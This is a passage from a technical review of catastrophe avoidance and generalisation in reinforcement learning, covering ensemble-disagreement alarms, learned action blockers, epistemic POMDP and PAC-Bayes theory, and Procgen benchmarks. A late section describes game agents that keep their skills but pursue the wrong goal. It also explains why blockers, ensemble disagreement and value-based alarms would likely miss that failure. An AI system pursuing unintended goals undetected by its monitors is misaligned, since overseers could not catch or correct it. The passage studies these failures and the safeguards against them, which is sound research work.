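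OATML also conjectures that ensembles make behaviour less coherent over time. Suppose some agents would jump over a pit immediately, while others would first take a longer run-up. Either plan might work, but if the balance between the agents shifts from one step to the next, the ensemble may begin the run-up and then jump before it has enough speed. The ensemble can therefore do worse than any single agent. This matters much less in the grid, because there is no momentum and the agent can reconsider at every step.

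Under the second conjecture, an ensemble corrects individual errors but also adds new ones, which would explain why it can fail to reduce catastrophes. This is still only a suspicion, and the overall catastrophe rates are not enough to distinguish it from the first conjecture.

### Disagreement as a warning

The ensemble was more useful as an alarm. Along with its policy, each PPO agent learns a value function, a network that estimates how much reward the agent will still collect from the current state. Kenton and colleagues combined the five estimates into a warning score:

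U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights that the experimenters choose. An alarm goes off when U crosses a threshold, and a human could then intervene.

Suppose α is −1 and β is 1, so the score U rises when the agents expect less reward or disagree more. In one state, the five estimates are 8.4, 7.8, 8.0, 7.6 and 8.2. Their mean is 8.0 and their standard deviation is about 0.3, so U is about −7.7. In another state, the estimates are 9, 8, 2, 10 and 6. Their mean is 7.0 and their standard deviation is about 2.8, so U is about −4.2. The means differ by only 1.0, but the scores differ by 3.5 because the agents disagree more in the second state.

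The researchers judged the score by its ROC curve, described earlier. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen moment before a catastrophe has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe moment. A useless alarm has an area of 0.5, and a perfect one has an area of 1.

OATML shows these curves for ensembles trained on 10 and 200 levels, and for catastrophes within one step and within ten steps. With 10 training levels and a one-step horizon, including σ predicted catastrophes better than using the mean alone. The benefit was smaller with the ten-step horizon and with 200 training levels. The smaller benefit with 200 levels makes sense if σ measures epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more training data.

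The timing limits the practical value of the result. One step before the agent lands in the lava, it is already in the air, so even a human with the same controls could not save it. A useful alarm would have to go off before take-off, about five steps ahead, and σ added less over that longer horizon. For a robot that can stop at once, a one-step warning might be enough. Later experiments on agents that ask for help examine what an expert can do after an alarm.

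The researchers also found that catastrophes were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten, and took this as support for their conjecture about delayed dangers. This is weak support because almost any event is easier to predict shortly before it happens. The confidence bands on the curves come from ten bootstrap samples of a single run with the same five agents, so they don't include variation between training runs.

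Other researchers have used similar signals. *Leave no Trace* (2017) uses an ensemble of value functions to decide when to abort an agent's attempt at a task. It compared optimistic, realistic and pessimistic ways of combining the ensemble's estimates. In a gridworld, only the optimistic rule led to efficient exploration, but in continuous control the choice made relatively little difference. This suggested that much of the ensemble's benefit came from less biased predictions in unfamiliar states rather than from a particular attitude to risk. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines uncertainty about a state's value in almost the same way as Kenton and colleagues, by adding up the distances of the ensemble's estimates from their average.

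### Later tests of the blocker

No one seems to have directly replicated either study, but two teams have tested versions of Saunders and colleagues' method. Both counted catastrophes during training, so their results provide little evidence of how the method performs in held-out environments.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) compared a standard policy-gradient agent, which learns its policy directly, with a hybrid agent on two grids. One grid is a four-by-four map with fire, and the other is Island Navigation, one of the *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the catastrophe is entering the water. The hybrid agent learns a model of the environment, uses it to plan, and then trains a policy that starts from its successful attempts. A human blocked dangerous actions for up to 1,000 steps before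 a blocker took over.

| Catastrophes during training | Without blocker | With blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, four-by-four grid | 162 | 54 |
| Hybrid agent, four-by-four grid | 49 | 7 |
| Standard agent, Island Navigation | 188 | 157 |
| Hybrid agent, Island Navigation | 100 | 22 |

The blocker reduced catastrophes in all four cases, but only by about a sixth for the standard agent in Island Navigation. This is surprising, because the blockers trained on 1,000 steps had recognised at least 96% of the catastrophic actions in separate test data from that environment. A good score on stored examples therefore did not guarantee good protection. The agent may have later reached situations that were rare in the labelled data, as in Road Runner.

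A blocker can also be useless despite high recall, the share of catastrophic actions that it recognises. Prakash and colleagues trained one on 750 human-labelled steps from the standard agent and measured a recall of 100%, but only 52% of the actions it flagged were catastrophic, and its overall accuracy was 55%. These figures imply that it also flagged nearly nine out of ten harmless actions. A blocker trained on the same number of steps from the hybrid agent missed 8% of the catastrophic actions but had an accuracy of 85%.

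*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addressed delayed catastrophes by combining an ensemble of four blockers with learned models of how the environment responds to actions. Before the agent acts, the models simulate its next several steps, and the blockers estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each one. If their averaged estimate exceeds a threshold at any step, a planner replaces the agent's action.

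In a game like CoinRun, the estimated probability of catastrophe for a badly timed jump might be 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.95 over the five steps to the lava. With a threshold of 0.5, a blocker that looks only at the first step would allow the jump. A blocker that simulates the jump through to the landing would stop it while the agent was still on the ground.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, including two versions of a task with a barrier. The agent could avoid the barrier at the last moment in one version but not in the other. The team reports fewer catastrophes than with the baselines, which included Saunders and colleagues' method adapted to continuous actions. That baseline used the same blocker and planner for replacing actions but did not look ahead. It also differed in its penalties and exploration, so the comparison does not isolate the effect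 of looking ahead.

In a held-out environment, such a method would depend on two learned components, the model and the blocker, instead of one. If the model simulates a safe landing where there is lava, even a perfect blocker will let the agent jump.

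## What theory says about why failures persist

Kenton and colleagues' agents crossed their training grids almost perfectly, but some stepped onto lava they could see in a new grid. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that such failures can occur because a limited set of training environments leaves an agent uncertain about how new ones work, and standard algorithms ignore this uncertainty. They propose an agent that adapts to what it finds, which works well as long as the agent survives its mistakes. Other theoretical work puts an upper limit on the failure rate in new environments, but only if they come from the same distribution as the training environments.

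### Information the agent cannot read

Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time, or follow an image of a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. A standard algorithm learns to use the map, because a network can learn to read every map from the training zoos without error. But if the network reads only 85% of the maps in new zoos correctly, the robot would do better there by looking through the windows.

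The map contains all the information the robot needs to find the otters, but the robot cannot read it reliably, so in practice their location is hidden from it. With enough training zoos, its map-reading accuracy would pass 95%, and using the map would become the better choice in new zoos too.

The researchers tested the idea with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to pick its category from ten options. It loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right or has made 20 attempts. On new pictures, a DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures either guessed correctly the first time or repeated the same wrong answer until the episode ended. Two variants with the same training performance did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first error, while the other tried the categories from most to least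 likely.

An agent that has mastered its training images guesses right the first time, so training does not teach it what to do after a wrong guess.

### The epistemic POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision process in which the agent does not see the whole state. Ghosh and colleagues construct one from the agent's own uncertainty and call it the epistemic POMDP. Let D be the evidence from training. The posterior P(M | D) is the probability, given D and some prior assumptions, that M is the process the agent will really face. Each episode then works as follows:

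1. Chance selects a process M according to P(M | D).
2. The agent acts in M and sees its states, but not which M it is in.
3. M stays the same until the episode ends.

In the guessing game, each M is a different way of assigning categories to all the pictures, and every M agrees with the training data. If J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in M, the expected return in the epistemic POMDP is

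J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M distributed according to P(M | D)

This equals the policy's expected return at test time if the prior is correct, because both quantities are the same average. The result is useful because it turns a question about generalisation into one about acting with hidden information, which researchers have studied for decades.

The best policy for a POMDP generally uses memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about M. Suppose the training data leave two possible categories for a picture, "shirt" with a probability of 80% and "coat" with 20%. An agent that always guesses "shirt" makes 0.2 × 20 = 4 errors on average, while one that switches to "coat" after an error makes 0.2. The best agent without memory guesses at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, so it guesses "shirt" two-thirds of the time and makes about 0.8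 errors.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) proves that when hidden conditions require different actions at the same observation, any nearly optimal agent must store information in memory that distinguishes these conditions. But even a good memory has limits in a single episode. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on a 2023 proof that, for some families of environments, no method can find the best policy for each environment, so it aims for good average performance.

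### Why success in training is a poor guide

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is very probably optimal can still have an arbitrarily low expected return. In their example, the action "switch" earns 1 point per step in one possible world and costs c points per step in another, while "stay" earns nothing in either. The second world has probability ε. An agent that always switches has an expected reward per step of

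(1 − ε) × 1 − ε × c = 1 − (c + 1)ε

If all the training environments were of the first kind, always switching would be optimal in every one. But its expected reward is negative once c exceeds 1/ε − 1, and it keeps falling as c grows. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss would lose half as much, and staying would lose nothing.

In another of their examples, the action that is best on average is wrong in every possible world. There are two equally likely worlds and two kinds of switch, each of which earns 1 point in one world and loses 2 in the other. Each switch averages −0.5, so an agent without memory should stay, although an agent that knew its world would never do so. If an ensemble has one network for each world, and each has learned the best policy for its world, "stay" gets no votes. Averaging the networks' Q-values would select it, because it has the highest average.

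Adding randomness can help an agent avoid repeating a mistake, as it does in the guessing game. Common methods make the agent take a random action now and then or reward it for keeping its policy unpredictable. Ghosh and colleagues show that such methods can fail badly if they ignore what the agent is uncertain about. For example, an agent might face a path that forks left or right ten times, with the goal at either the far left or the far right end. Any other end sends it back to the start. Without memory, the agent's best policy is to choose a side at random at the first fork and stick to it, which reaches the goal in half of all attempts. If the agent also strays 10% of the time at each later fork, it succeeds in only 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%, of attempts. With 50 forks, the figure is about 0.3%.

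Moving at random is itself dangerous near lava. If an agent makes a random move on 5% of its steps, choosing among four directions, each step it takes beside a lava cell has about a 1.25% chance of landing on it. Over ten such steps, the risk of a catastrophe is about 12%.

### When the first mistake is fatal

In the guessing game, an agent that makes an error loses one point and can then try the next category, but an agent that steps onto lava cannot try again. The epistemic POMDP can include such outcomes, but its optimal policy then depends on how heavily the reward function penalises them.

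Suppose an agent stands in front of a shortcut to the goal. Given its training, the shortcut is safe with a probability of 0.9 and leads into lava with a probability of 0.1. The goal is worth +1, lava −1, and waiting until time runs out 0. The expected return of the shortcut is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8

so an agent that maximises expected return takes it and accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe. If lava costs c instead, the expected return is 0.9 − 0.1c, and waiting is better only if c is above 9. This is the earlier threshold, 1/ε − 1, with ε = 0.1. To make the agent refuse a risk of 1 in 10,000, the penalty would have to exceed 9,999.

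Kenton and colleagues write that avoiding catastrophes matters much more in the real world than solving most environments. Their rewards of +1 and −1 do not reflect this priority, because a catastrophe lowers the total reward only as much as a success raises it. A larger penalty would reflect it, but the agent also has to estimate probabilities accurately. If the agent estimates the risk of lava at 1% when it is really 10%, it will take the shortcut even with a penalty of 50.

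Maximising expected return does not always make an agent reckless, though. Suppose the agent can look along the shortcut first, which lowers its return by 0.05, and then wait if it sees lava. Its expected return is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, compared with 0.8 without looking, and it never has a catastrophe. Looking is the best policy even with the original penalty of 1, just as the zookeeper does better by checking the windows. But standard training does not teach the agent to look, because looking only lowers its return in a grid it already knows. Theorems on asking for help cover a related option, in which the agent lets an expert decide.

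A more cautious approach is to choose the policy that does best in the worst plausible world:

maximise over π the minimum over M of J_M(π)

In the shortcut example, the worst result is −1 for taking the shortcut and 0 for waiting, so the agent waits. It would also wait if the risk were one in a million, as long as a world with lava counted as plausible. This prevents the catastrophe but can reduce the solve rate to zero.

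Optimising for the worst case helps when a policy must cope with every model in a family. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) compares policies by their worst result across such a family. On one benchmark, that result was −284 for the best policy optimised for a single model and −206 for a policy optimised for the worst case.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use two slot machines to show how caution can lower an agent's return. The first machine pays out half the time and supplied all the training data, while the second is unknown. The models in an ensemble trained on these data disagreed roughly ten times as much about the unknown machine as about the first. A cautious agent that subtracts a large enough penalty for this disagreement never plays the unknown machine.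 An agent that maximises expected return tries it briefly, then keeps to the better machine. Over 100 plays, this second agent earns slightly less than the cautious one if the unknown machine is worse, and clearly more if that machine is better.

On 33 standard datasets, Ni and colleagues' algorithm, which also maximises expected return, performed about as well as leading cautious methods. This is a good argument against automatic caution when a bad trial loses only a little reward, but it does not apply to a machine that might injure the player on the first try.

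Combining an ensemble involves the same choice. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, is optimistic and keeps an action available if any of its policies favours it. A safety filter could do the opposite and reject an action if any network predicts a catastrophe. Optimism prevents the agent from getting stuck, but it also lets one overconfident network keep a fatal action available.

### Why a larger penalty may change little

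Raising the penalty for entering lava from 1 to 100 does not change the best policy in a training grid that the agent already knows and where it can walk around the lava. The larger penalty changes the best policy only if the agent has to act under uncertainty.

The agent also has to keep experiencing the penalty to learn from it. If a share q of training episodes end in a catastrophe, a penalty of c lowers the average return by q × c. Once q is zero, the penalty no longer affects the average return, however large c is. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that agents tend to forget catastrophic states that their improved policies no longer visit, and then return to them. Saunders and colleagues later suspected the same forgetting in Pong. To prevent it, Lipton and colleagues trained a second network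 to predict imminent catastrophes and used its predictions as a penalty in Q-learning. The agent can then receive a penalty for approaching danger without having another accident.

Continued exploration is an exception. Kenton and colleagues' DQN agents still took a random action on 5% of their steps late in training, so they kept stepping onto lava. A larger penalty could therefore affect what the agent learns about unfamiliar grids. DQN minimises the squared error of its estimates, so if it can't distinguish certain situations, its estimate approaches their average value. If one in ten of these situations leads to lava, with penalty c, and the rest lead to the goal, the estimate approaches 0.9 − 0.1c, the value of the shortcut, which is negative when c is above 9. But a network that has memorised every training grid can distinguish all of its training situations, so minimising the error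 doesn't require averaging them.

Exploration can also show an agent parts of its training environments that it would otherwise miss. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) introduces Explore-Go, which adds phases of pure exploration and trains the agent from the states where they end. Across 20 training runs in a labyrinth seen from the agent's viewpoint, Explore-Go significantly improved performance in unseen settings, while training performance stayed about the same. The task was to find a green vest, so this is only indirect evidence about catastrophes.

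### What a sample of environments can guarantee

Even without knowing why an agent fails, researchers can sometimes use its training record to limit how often it will fail in new environments. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, adapted a method from the theory of supervised learning. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". They treat each environment as one data point and proceed as follows:

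1. Before seeing the training environments, they choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies, called the prior.
2. They use N training environments to choose a new distribution P, which favours policies that do well.
3. In a new environment, the robot uses a policy selected at random according to P.

The theorem applies to any cost between 0 and 1. If a catastrophe costs 1 and every other outcome costs 0, the average cost is the catastrophe rate. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

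true rate ≤ training rate + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)] / 2N )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), measures how far training has moved P from the prior P₀, and is zero if training has changed nothing. Fitting the policies more closely to these particular environments weakens the guarantee, unless N is large enough to compensate.

For example, suppose there are 50 policies with equal prior probability, and training selects one that had no catastrophe in 1,000 environments. The divergence is then ln 50, or about 3.9. With δ = 0.01, the other logarithm is about 8.8, so the bound is √(12.7 / 2000), or about 8%. A tighter version of the theorem, which Majumdar and colleagues use for their final results, gives about 1.3%, or about 0.14% with 10,000 environments.

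A test on 1,000 held-out environments with no catastrophes would give an even lower bound, about 0.5% at the same confidence level. But the PAC-Bayes bound needs no held-out environments, because it uses the ones the agent trained on. It becomes looser as the divergence grows, and the divergence can be large for a neural network. If the divergence were 500 instead of 3.9, the tighter bound after 1,000 training environments without a catastrophe would be about 40%.

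Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that drove at a fixed speed among 20 to 40 cylinders. It had a choice of 50 steering rules. They estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 further environments:

| Training environments | Upper bound on collision rate (99% confidence) | Estimated true collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
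| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The bound held in every case and came closer to the true rate as N grew. But the robot became hardly any safer, perhaps because none of the 50 rules could do much better. Minimising the bound during training did improve performance in a separate test with a robot arm, where a neural network trained this way failed to grasp 18% of 1,000 new objects, compared with 22% for a network trained only to minimise its training cost. The team also computed a bound for a small drone.

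The bound applies to the average over policies drawn from P, so a single policy may be much worse. If the average catastrophe rate is 1.3%, a policy drawn one time in 50 could have a rate of 65%. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed policy may be preferable when safety is critical.

The theorem also requires independent data. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that typical reinforcement learning violates this assumption and the assumption that losses are bounded. Majumdar and colleagues avoid both problems by counting whole environments, instead of single steps, as data points and keeping the cost between 0 and 1. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025), Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues instead derive a bound for dependent steps. Their bound accounts for the mixing time, which is roughly how long a process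 takes to lose the influence of its starting state.

### Why the guarantee lapses after a shift

Like the rule of three, the basic bound does not cover environments from a different distribution. Majumdar and colleagues extended the theorem to new distributions whose divergence from the old one is at most a known number B. Even a small B can weaken the guarantee considerably. In the example with 1,000 training environments, setting B to 0.08 raises the bound from 1.3% to about 8%.

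They tested this extension with larger obstacles. The average radius rose by 0.11 metres, or 41% of the robot's own radius, which gave a divergence of about 0.08. With 10,000 training environments, the bound on the collision rate was 18.5%, while the estimated true rate was only 8.0%.

The researchers could calculate B here because they designed both distributions. Someone deploying a robot in a real building would have to guess it. If the new environments include something that could never have occurred in training, the divergence is infinite and there is no useful bound.

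### Which causes of failure the theory explains

The epistemic POMDP and the PAC-Bayes bound both account for failures caused by too few training environments. When there are few, many possible worlds remain consistent with what the agent has seen, and the bound is loose. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also proves that reusing a fixed set of environments distorts the dynamics the agent learns from. But none of these results predicts how many environments a particular network needs. They also don't show that the lava in Kenton and colleagues' grids posed a hard choice like the shortcut. A detour there usually had no downside, so an agent that took its own uncertainty into account would have had good reason to avoid the lava even with a penalty of 1.

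Shared errors are a problem for the epistemic POMDP in practice because researchers often use an ensemble to approximate the posterior, with each network representing one possible world. If all nine networks wrongly rate a fatal action as safe, the true world is missing from the ensemble, and neither an optimistic nor a cautious rule can recover it. The theory does not explain why separately trained networks make the same mistakes. The PAC-Bayes bound still holds when networks share errors, because it depends on the failures that occur rather than on the networks' estimates.

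Both frameworks can represent delayed catastrophes, since they count the outcome of the whole episode. Neither explains why networks would generalise less well about delayed dangers, which Kenton and colleagues conjectured was happening in CoinRun. The epistemic POMDP does show one way delay makes catastrophes harder to avoid. An agent can adapt only if the evidence arrives before the decisive action, and an agent that misjudges a jump may get that evidence only after it has jumped.

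Of the causes of failure, the theory covers distribution shift least. Performance in the epistemic POMDP is equivalent to test performance only if the prior gives the right weight to the changed environments, and a designer who did not foresee the change is unlikely to have included them in the prior.

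## Game benchmarks: more varied training and other ways of learning

If agents fail in new environments because they trained on too few, the simplest remedy is to train on more. Game benchmarks suit this question because a program can generate as many levels as an experimenter wants. In CoinRun, the share of new levels an agent solved rose from 67% to 98% as the number of training levels grew from 100 to 16,000. Two later methods, LEEP and ExpGen, help agents generalize better from a few hundred levels by changing what they do when uncertain. But almost all of these studies report scores rather than deaths, so they give only indirect evidence about catastrophes. Even an agent trained on many levels can learn to pursue the wrong goal.

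### How many levels an agent needs

In a procedurally generated game, a program builds each level from a random seed. Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun this way in 2018. The full game has fixed and moving obstacles, and touching one kills the agent. A level ends when the agent dies, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives a reward, so the score is the share of levels the agent solves.

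The team trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply of them. They compared a small three-layer network with a deeper one and tested both on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the average share of levels solved over five training runs.

| Training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels |
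|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 66.6% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 80.3% | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 97.7% |
| 4,000 | 78.4% | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Unlimited | 90.0% | 98.3% | 98.1% |

The choice of network mattered as much as the number of levels. With 2,000 training levels, the deeper network solved 90.9% of new levels, slightly more than the small network did with unlimited training levels. With only 100 training levels, the deeper network had no advantage.

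Other games need more training levels. In a maze game where the agent sees only the area around it, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes but 87% of new ones. The gap nearly closed with 64,000 training mazes.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) tested how general the pattern was with Procgen, a new set of 16 procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun. They trained PPO agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap in performance between training levels and new ones took as many as 10,000 training levels. Larger networks again generalised better.

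In another experiment, the agents played the levels in a fixed order, advancing only when they completed a level, much as in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### What a higher score says about deaths

In a game like CoinRun, where an agent either succeeds or fails, the solve rate sets a ceiling on deaths:

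catastrophe rate ≤ 1 − solve rate

The deeper network failed on 33% of new levels after training on 100 levels and on 2.2% after training on 16,000. Failures include both deaths and timeouts, so the network trained on 16,000 levels died on at most 2.2% of new levels. This is good evidence that training on more levels reduces deaths, unless nearly all the failures after training on 100 levels were timeouts.

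A moderate solve rate puts only a loose ceiling on the death rate. Suppose an agent solves 60% of levels, dies in 10% and runs out of time in 30%. A new training method raises the solve rate to 75% and cuts timeouts to 5%, but doubles the death rate to 20%. This could happen if the method makes a cautious agent take more risks.

In some Procgen games, the score can't be used to set an upper limit on how often the agent dies. In BigFish, the agent earns a small reward for each smaller fish it eats, and the episode ends if a larger fish eats it. An agent that eats twenty fish before dying therefore scores higher than one that eats ten before dying. Cobbe and colleagues describe no deadly hazards in Maze, where the agent looks for cheese, or in Heist, where it looks for a gem behind locked doors, so progress on these two games reflects better navigation.

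### Regularisation and random actions

Regularisation is a general name for methods that discourage overfitting. In their 2018 study, Cobbe and colleagues tried several on agents with 500 CoinRun training levels:

- L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights
- dropout
- batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network
- data augmentation, which here covered parts of each image with randomly coloured rectangles.

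Each of these improved generalisation, though dropout helped less than L2 regularisation. Combining the three methods other than dropout was only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they address similar causes of poor generalisation.

Making the agent's behaviour more random during training helped more than any of them. Replacing some of its actions with random ones worked, and so did rewarding it for keeping its policy unpredictable. Zhang and colleagues had found that added randomness did not reliably prevent overfitting in mazes, so the benefit probably depends on the game, as Cobbe and colleagues also expected.

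The solve rates rose, so total failures fell, but the study does not separate deaths from timeouts. Kenton and colleagues did count deaths in their simplified CoinRun, where dropout did not help.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means training an agent on environments drawn at random from a wide, fixed distribution. Researchers may vary the friction, the textures or the layout, so that the agent learns behaviour that works across all these variations. The method is common in robotics, where it helps transfer a policy from a simulator to the real world. Training on an unlimited supply of CoinRun levels applies the same idea to a game.

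A weakness of training on varied levels is that a rare kind of level hardly affects the agent's average performance. If one training level in 1,000 contains a certain hazard, an agent that dies in every such level can still solve 99.9% of the training levels. If the hazard later becomes common, the same agent will die often. Variety therefore protects the agent only if dangerous cases are frequent enough in training for it to learn from them.

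### LEEP: policies that learn to agree

Often more levels are not available. In 2021, Ghosh and colleagues designed LEEP to approximate the best policy for their epistemic POMDP. It trains four policies together:

1. For each policy, LEEP draws a separate set of levels from the training levels, at random and with replacement. The four sets overlap, but each leaves out some levels.
2. Each policy plays only the levels in its own set and learns from them with PPO.
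3. A penalty is added to each policy's loss for differing from the combined policy.
4. The combined policy gives every action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, and then rescales these values so that they add up to 1.

In symbols, the combined policy and the loss for policy i are

π(a|s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a|s) / Σ maxᵢ πᵢ(a′|s), summed over all actions a′

Lᵢ = L(PPO) + α KL(πᵢ‖π)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier, and Ghosh and colleagues set its weight α to 1. The resampling makes the four policies differ in situations where the training levels leave the best action uncertain. The penalty then pushes them towards a common policy that keeps several actions possible in those situations.

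Suppose three policies go left with 90% probability and a fourth goes right with 80% probability. The highest values are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so the combined policy goes right 47% of the time, compared with 27.5% for a plain average. Going right more often helps if the left path is a dead end, but not if there is lava on the right.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. LEEP had a higher return than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same return on BigFish. LEEP's four policies together used the same number of environment steps as the single PPO agent, so the comparison was fair in the amount of training experience.

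The difference was especially clear in Maze with only 50 training levels. PPO's return on new mazes fell as training went on and ended below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline. PPO probably did worse than random because a random agent sometimes reaches the cheese by chance, while one that is confident in a wrong action can keep walking into the same wall until time runs out.

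The team also tested which parts of LEEP mattered. In Maze, an ensemble of four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the benefit did not come only from using an ensemble. Replacing the maximum with an average also lowered the return.

All these results measure return. LEEP's advantage is clearest in mazes, where a wrong turn only wastes time. Dodgeball is more relevant to safety because touching a wall ends the game and enemies throw balls at the agent, but an agent can earn a higher return there by hitting more enemies before it loses, even if it loses just as often.

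### ExpGen: exploring when the ensemble disagrees

LEEP acts more randomly where its policies disagree, but random steps are an inefficient way to search a maze. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) replaces those random steps with a policy trained to explore. Its algorithm, ExpGen, also trains an ensemble of reward-seeking agents. In a new level, ExpGen takes the ensemble's action if its members agree. If they disagree, ExpGen follows the exploration policy until it reaches a place where its members may agree again.

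The exploration policy is trained without the game's reward. Its own reward is higher the more its current image differs from the most similar images earlier in the same episode, so it learns to visit as many different places as possible. It has a memory because it needs to keep track of where it has been.

This behaviour carried over to new levels much better than reward-seeking did. With 200 training mazes, the exploration score was 1.7% lower on new mazes than on the training mazes, while the gap for agents trained on the game's reward was 38.8%. According to the researchers, this is because reward leads to specific behaviour that an agent can memorise, whereas exploration is more varied and harder to memorise.

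An experiment with mazes whose walls and goals were invisible showed how far memorising can go. An agent with memory solved 85% of its 128 training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones. The agent can bump into a few walls, work out which training maze it is in and then repeat the solution it memorised.

After training on 200 levels, ExpGen solved 83% of new levels in Maze and 74% in Heist. The best earlier method solved 66% in Maze. In 2023 ExpGen's results were the best on both games, but they don't measure how often the agent failed catastrophically.

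ExpGen responds to disagreement by exploring, whereas the alarm that Kenton and colleagues built could have called a human. Exploring is sensible in a maze but could be fatal next to lava. The method may limit this danger because its exploration policy gets less reward when an episode ends early. The policy therefore learns to avoid anything that ends an episode, even the cheese in Maze, and in a game with deadly obstacles the same incentive would favour staying alive. The exploration score also held up fairly well in two games with such obstacles, falling by 8.5% in Jumper and 4.3% in Miner, but it does not measure how often the agent died.

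Other methods let the agent try again. In *Improving generalization to new environments and removing catastrophic forgetting in Reinforcement Learning*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2022) kept a pool of agents, each trained on one environment, and tested them one after another in a new environment until one succeeded. They assumed that trying many policies does no harm. But in one of their own games, a submarine has to avoid blocks and a collision ends the episode, so finding the right agent could take several collisions.

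### Competent behaviour towards the wrong goal

The agents described so far failed because they had not learned to handle a new level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated a different failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

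The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only getting the coin. But running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor one over the other. Adding more levels of the same kind would not have changed this.

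The success rate can overstate how well an agent has learned to pursue the coin. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes an agent with the same amount of training that got the moved coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for the paper's baseline agent, which often hits the coin by accident while running to the right.

The safeguards described earlier would probably miss this failure. A blocker trained to detect steps into lava would not intervene, because the agent avoids the lava. Disagreement within an ensemble may not reveal the failure either. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several training runs, so separately trained networks are likely to agree on running past the coin.

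Value estimates would be no better as a warning. In 950 images from different stages of the game, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to the agent's estimate of its future reward. The estimate was highest at the end of the level, with or without a coin, so an alarm triggered by low estimates would be least likely to go off there.

Missing a coin is an acceptable failure, not a catastrophe, but Langosco and colleagues argue that pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can reach very bad states that an incompetent one would not. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past a coin halfway through a level must also survive the second half. The experiment does not show whether agents died more often as a result, because the team combined dying and getting stuck into one category and measured it only on levels like the training ones.

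### How much variety corrects the goal

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level learned to fetch them from anywhere.

Other tasks need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When they let the cheese appear in a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

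In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured such thresholds for domain randomisation in three grid games. In two of them, agents learned the intended goal only when about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the wrong one. In the third, about 1% was enough. A designer can't know the threshold for a new task in advance, and may not know which wrong goal to look for.

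### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting the training process find the informative levels itself. They use regret, the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets:

regret(π, level) = best possible return − return of π

Domain randomisation maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax-regret training instead aims to minimise the policy's highest regret on any level. It is a form of adversarial training in which a second program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels with high regret for the agent to train on.

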